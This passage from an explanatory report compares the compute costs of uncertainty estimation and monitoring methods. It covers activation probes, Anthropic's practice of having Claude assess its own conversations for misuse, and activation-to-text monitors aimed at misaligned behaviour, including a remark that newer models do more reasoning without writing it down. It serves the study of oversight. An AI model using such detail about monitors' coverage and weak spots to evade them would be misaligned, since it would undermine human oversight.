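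The compute figures should carry over to uncertainty estimation, because a probe does the same arithmetic whatever its labels mean. The error rates probably won't, because a prompt usually contains the evidence that a user wants help with an attack, whereas the evidence that an answer is wrong may exist only outside the model. The paper's probes also score only prompts, so their results don't show how well a probe would work on Gemini's answers.

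### Having the model assess itself

Anthropic scores conversations for misuse by asking the model that wrote the responses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each of Claude's responses, that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 as one of several safeguards.

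Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they exclude misuse that both methods missed.

The method takes little compute because the conversation is still in the KV cache when Claude assesses it. If the instruction takes 50 tokens, the assessment takes 40, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the method adds 10% to the cost of the ordinary chat query and 0.5% to that of the long-document query.

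A provider could ask for a confidence score in the same way. With the conversation still in the cache, asking in a second request would add only 3% to the ordinary chat query instead of 55%. The difference is larger for the long document, where the provider's extra compute would be under 0.2%. A customer who asked the same question in a second request would pay 98% more at full price, or about 30% more with prompt caching at OpenAI's rates, most of which is the surcharge for storing the document. (Requesting the score as part of the original answer avoids this.)

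Compute is therefore a weak reason for a provider not to collect stated confidence on every answer. A better reason is that stated confidence ranked answers only moderately well in tests of models without special training. A provider would also have to decide what to do with the scores. Anthropic can send an urgent misuse flag to a reviewer, but nobody could review every doubtful answer on a service of that size.

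### Translating activations into text

Anthropic also runs monitors that read the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that tools for translating this activity into text now underlie production monitors, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors are meant to catch misaligned behaviour, not factual errors.

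One reason Lindsey gives for reading activations is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This also matters for uncertainty estimation. If a model's hidden states represent a contradiction that doesn't appear in its output, the lab may be able to detect it, but a customer who can read only the text can't.

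*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Its two modules both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to retain information about the vector. Training doesn't explicitly require the description to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training. They released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so operators of those models can try the tool.

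Reading activations this way takes far more compute than using a probe, because the first module is as large as the model itself. If each description were 100 tokens long, describing every token of a 300-token answer would take 30,000 generated tokens, compared with 3,000 for sampling ten extra answers of the same length. Describing only ten of the answer's tokens would take 1,000.
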